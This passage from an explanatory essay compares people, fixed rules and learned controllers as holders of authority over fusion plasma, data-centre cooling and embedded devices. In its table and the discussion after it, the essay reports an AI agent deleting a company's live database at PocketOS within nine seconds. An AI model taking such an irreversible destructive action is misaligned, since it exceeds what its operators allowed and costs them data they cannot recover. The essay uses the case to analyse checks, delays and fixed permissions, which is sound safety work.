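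Building managers found it difficult to write down the limits. They could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they could not list every such situation in advance. Some of the limits they wrote left the controller with no permitted action, and others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. A person may therefore need to keep some authority whatever the deadline, because part of the rule exists only in that person's judgement.

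The learned controller also had trouble selecting an action in time. It had a minute, more than a million times as long as the network at TCV had, but it had to compare about 100,000 possible actions. The TCV network was quicker because Degrave and colleagues designed it to meet its shorter deadline.

Luo's controller used 9% less energy than the conventional one at one site and 13% less at the other. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reported savings of 14 to 21% over 2,000 hours in a working data centre, with no violations of safety or operating limits. That is encouraging, but a system that broke a limit once every four weeks on average would still have about a 5% chance of running for 2,000 hours without a violation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real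 deployments has not kept pace with the development of algorithms.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

Some harm builds up over many decisions that each look acceptable. A cooling plant with several chillers should share the work among them so that one does not wear out early. Running the same chiller for another five minutes does almost no damage, but the controller makes about 6,000 such choices in three weeks. Luo and colleagues found that limits on each chiller's share of the running time applied over several weeks, much further ahead than their controller could usefully predict. They did not let it control the order in which chillers start and stop.

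Uneven wear among chillers leaves a long time to respond, but it is hard to say when that time begins. A counter that adds up each chiller's hours would easily detect the wear, which a monitor that checks one decision at a time would never do. A fixed rule that keeps a running total can therefore be the best protection against a very slow harm.

Fixed rules can also fail slowly. When only one chiller is running, its outlet temperature should match the temperature in the shared pipe it feeds. Luo and colleagues plotted these temperatures against each other for each chiller and found that the sensors had drifted apart. If a sensor comes to read 1°C too low, a fixed upper limit lets the water get 1°C warmer than intended, and no single reading looks wrong. Daily retraining let the learned controller correct for some of these errors, which made it safer than a fixed threshold in that respect.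 But it also means that nobody can verify the controller once and rely on the result.

### Other ways to divide authority

Which controller should make a decision depends on more than the deadline. If the harm would be irreversible, a check has to come before the action. The larger the harm, the more evidence people need about a controller before they give it authority. A fixed rule works only if people can define the hazard as a measurable condition. Giving a learned controller final authority over a grave hazard requires a way to verify the controller. A backup needs its own sensors.

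The table applies each of these tests to three decisions, the last of which is the deletion an agent carried out at PocketOS. Each cell gives the relevant fact and the arrangement it favours.

| Basis | Holding a plasma in a research tokamak | Adjusting a data centre's cooling | Deleting a company's live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Milliseconds: anyone but a person | Minutes: a person, rule or model | Nine seconds at PocketOS: anyone but a person |
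| Can people undo the harm? | Usually, by starting another discharge: a model is acceptable | Usually, by restoring the old settings: a model is acceptable | Only with a copy out of the agent's reach: delay the action or check it first |
| Size of the harm | Usually tolerable: a model is acceptable | Large if servers overheat: a model within fixed limits | Large: a person or a strict rule |
| Is the hazard measurable? | Coil voltage is, the plasma's future path is not: a rule for part of the decision | Some limits are hard to write down: rules, with a person able to override | The deletion is, but not whether anyone wants it: a rule that asks a person |
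| Can engineers verify the controller? | Not a network with 90 inputs: a simpler controller | Not one that retrains daily: fixed limits | Not a language model: a fixed permission |
| Are the sensors independent? | They can be: a separate trip | Not if both checks read one drifting sensor: a separate sensor | A permission check needs no information from the agent: a fixed permission |

The bases for the division conflict most clearly in plasma control. A simpler controller would be easier to verify, but the harm from a failure is usually tolerable and the experimenters can start again, so they can reasonably use a network that nobody has fully checked. A power plant could have an equally short deadline, but a failure there would do far more harm, so the division of authority should be different even with the same response time.

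In data-centre cooling, response time does not rule out any division of control between a model and hard-coded rules. Operators can usually restore the old settings, which is a reason to let a model choose new ones. But nobody can verify a model that keeps changing, which is a reason for fixed limits. Together, these reasons lead to Google's arrangement, in which a model chooses settings within fixed limits.

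Response time is a misleading guide in the database case. A designer relying on it would look for a reviewer that can respond within nine seconds, such as another model. But because the harm may be permanent, there is reason to slow the deletion down instead, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. Since designers can change the time available in this way, response time cannot be the whole basis for dividing authority.

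A designer could combine the tests by first using response time to exclude any candidate that is too slow, then using the size and permanence of the possible harm to decide how much evidence the remaining candidates need. Verification is one way to provide that evidence, and a fixed limit on a measurable hazard reduces how much the learned controller needs. This order is a judgement rather than an established method, and it doesn't produce a single score, but it avoids treating speed as evidence of safety.

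### Training the response time

Some researchers would let the controller learn how quickly to respond. Patel, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Layered Architecture for Adaptive, Distributed and Continuous Control*, train two neural networks that act at different rates. In the more successful version, the slow network learns first. The fast network then learns to correct it:

command = slow network's action + fast network's action

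The system limits the command to the machine's minimum and maximum. The fast network loses reward in proportion to the size of its corrections, so it learns to intervene only when the benefit outweighs the lost reward. During testing, the system discards corrections that would change the command by less than a set threshold.

In a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum and balancing it, the fast network learned to intervene only when the pendulum was upright and needed fine control. On a similar task, balancing a pole, the system repeated its previous action 75% of the time, compared with 1% for an ordinary network, and both achieved the maximum score. Repeating actions makes movement smoother but does not save computation, because the fast network still has to run at every step. In simulated walking and hopping with delays, the layered system scored about 14% higher than the ordinary network,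 but each result came from only five trials.

In the pole task, the system did badly when the fast network intervened very rarely. The slow network acted 12.5 times a second and the fast one up to 25. Performance fell when the combined average was between 12.5 and 12.55 actions a second, meaning the fast network added at most one action every 20 seconds. This weakness is worrying because an emergency controller would also intervene rarely, though the problem appeared in one simulated task.

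The design guarantees that the command stays between the minimum and the maximum, but not that the fast network will act when it should. The network learns when to respond, so even if it can react within 40 milliseconds, it could still fail to react to an emergency unlike anything in its training. Patel and colleagues suggest that the method can identify states that need urgent action. That seems a safer use for it, since engineers could study those states and write a fixed protection for the dangerous ones.

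### Wiring in the permitted actions

Sudhakar (2026), in *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems*, proposes building the limits into a circuit instead. A camera feeds a set of small neural networks. Each network determines one thing, such as what kind of object is in view, and sends the result as a number to a separate chip. The chip looks up the combination of results in a fixed table and switches on one of a few actions that the manufacturer has wired in. Any combination missing from the table leads to a safe action, such as doing nothing or calling a person.

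The estimated response time is 11 to 15 milliseconds, of which the lookup takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. For a factory inspection line, the permitted actions might be to pass a part, reject it, flag it for a person or halt the line. The device can take only these actions, even if somebody has tampered with the neural networks. This guarantee holds if the chip works, the link to it delivers the right numbers and the actuators respond correctly.

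The guarantee does not cover whether the device chooses the right action. Sudhakar says that a network that mistakes a defective part for a good one will make the circuit pass it. The chip also receives only each network's most likely answer, so it treats a 51% guess the same as a 99% one. Limiting the set of actions is enough for safety only if every action in it is safe in every situation. The proposal also covers a drone that intercepts other drones, where a permitted strike on the wrong target would be disastrous.

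Repeating a permitted action can also cause harm. One suggested medical device could give a patient either of two drugs. Its circuit treats each camera image separately and does not count doses, so it could give a permitted dose repeatedly. In the 737 MAX crashes, the harm from MCAS similarly came from repeating a movement that its designers had allowed. A circuit could include a counter or a minimum interval between doses, but someone would first have to recognise the hazard and choose the limit.

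The design also needs a safe action to fall back on, which a walking robot may not have. Sudhakar has not yet built a prototype, and some details need work. In one example, a network chooses among 500 kinds of object, but the link sends each answer as an 8-bit number, which can take only 256 values.
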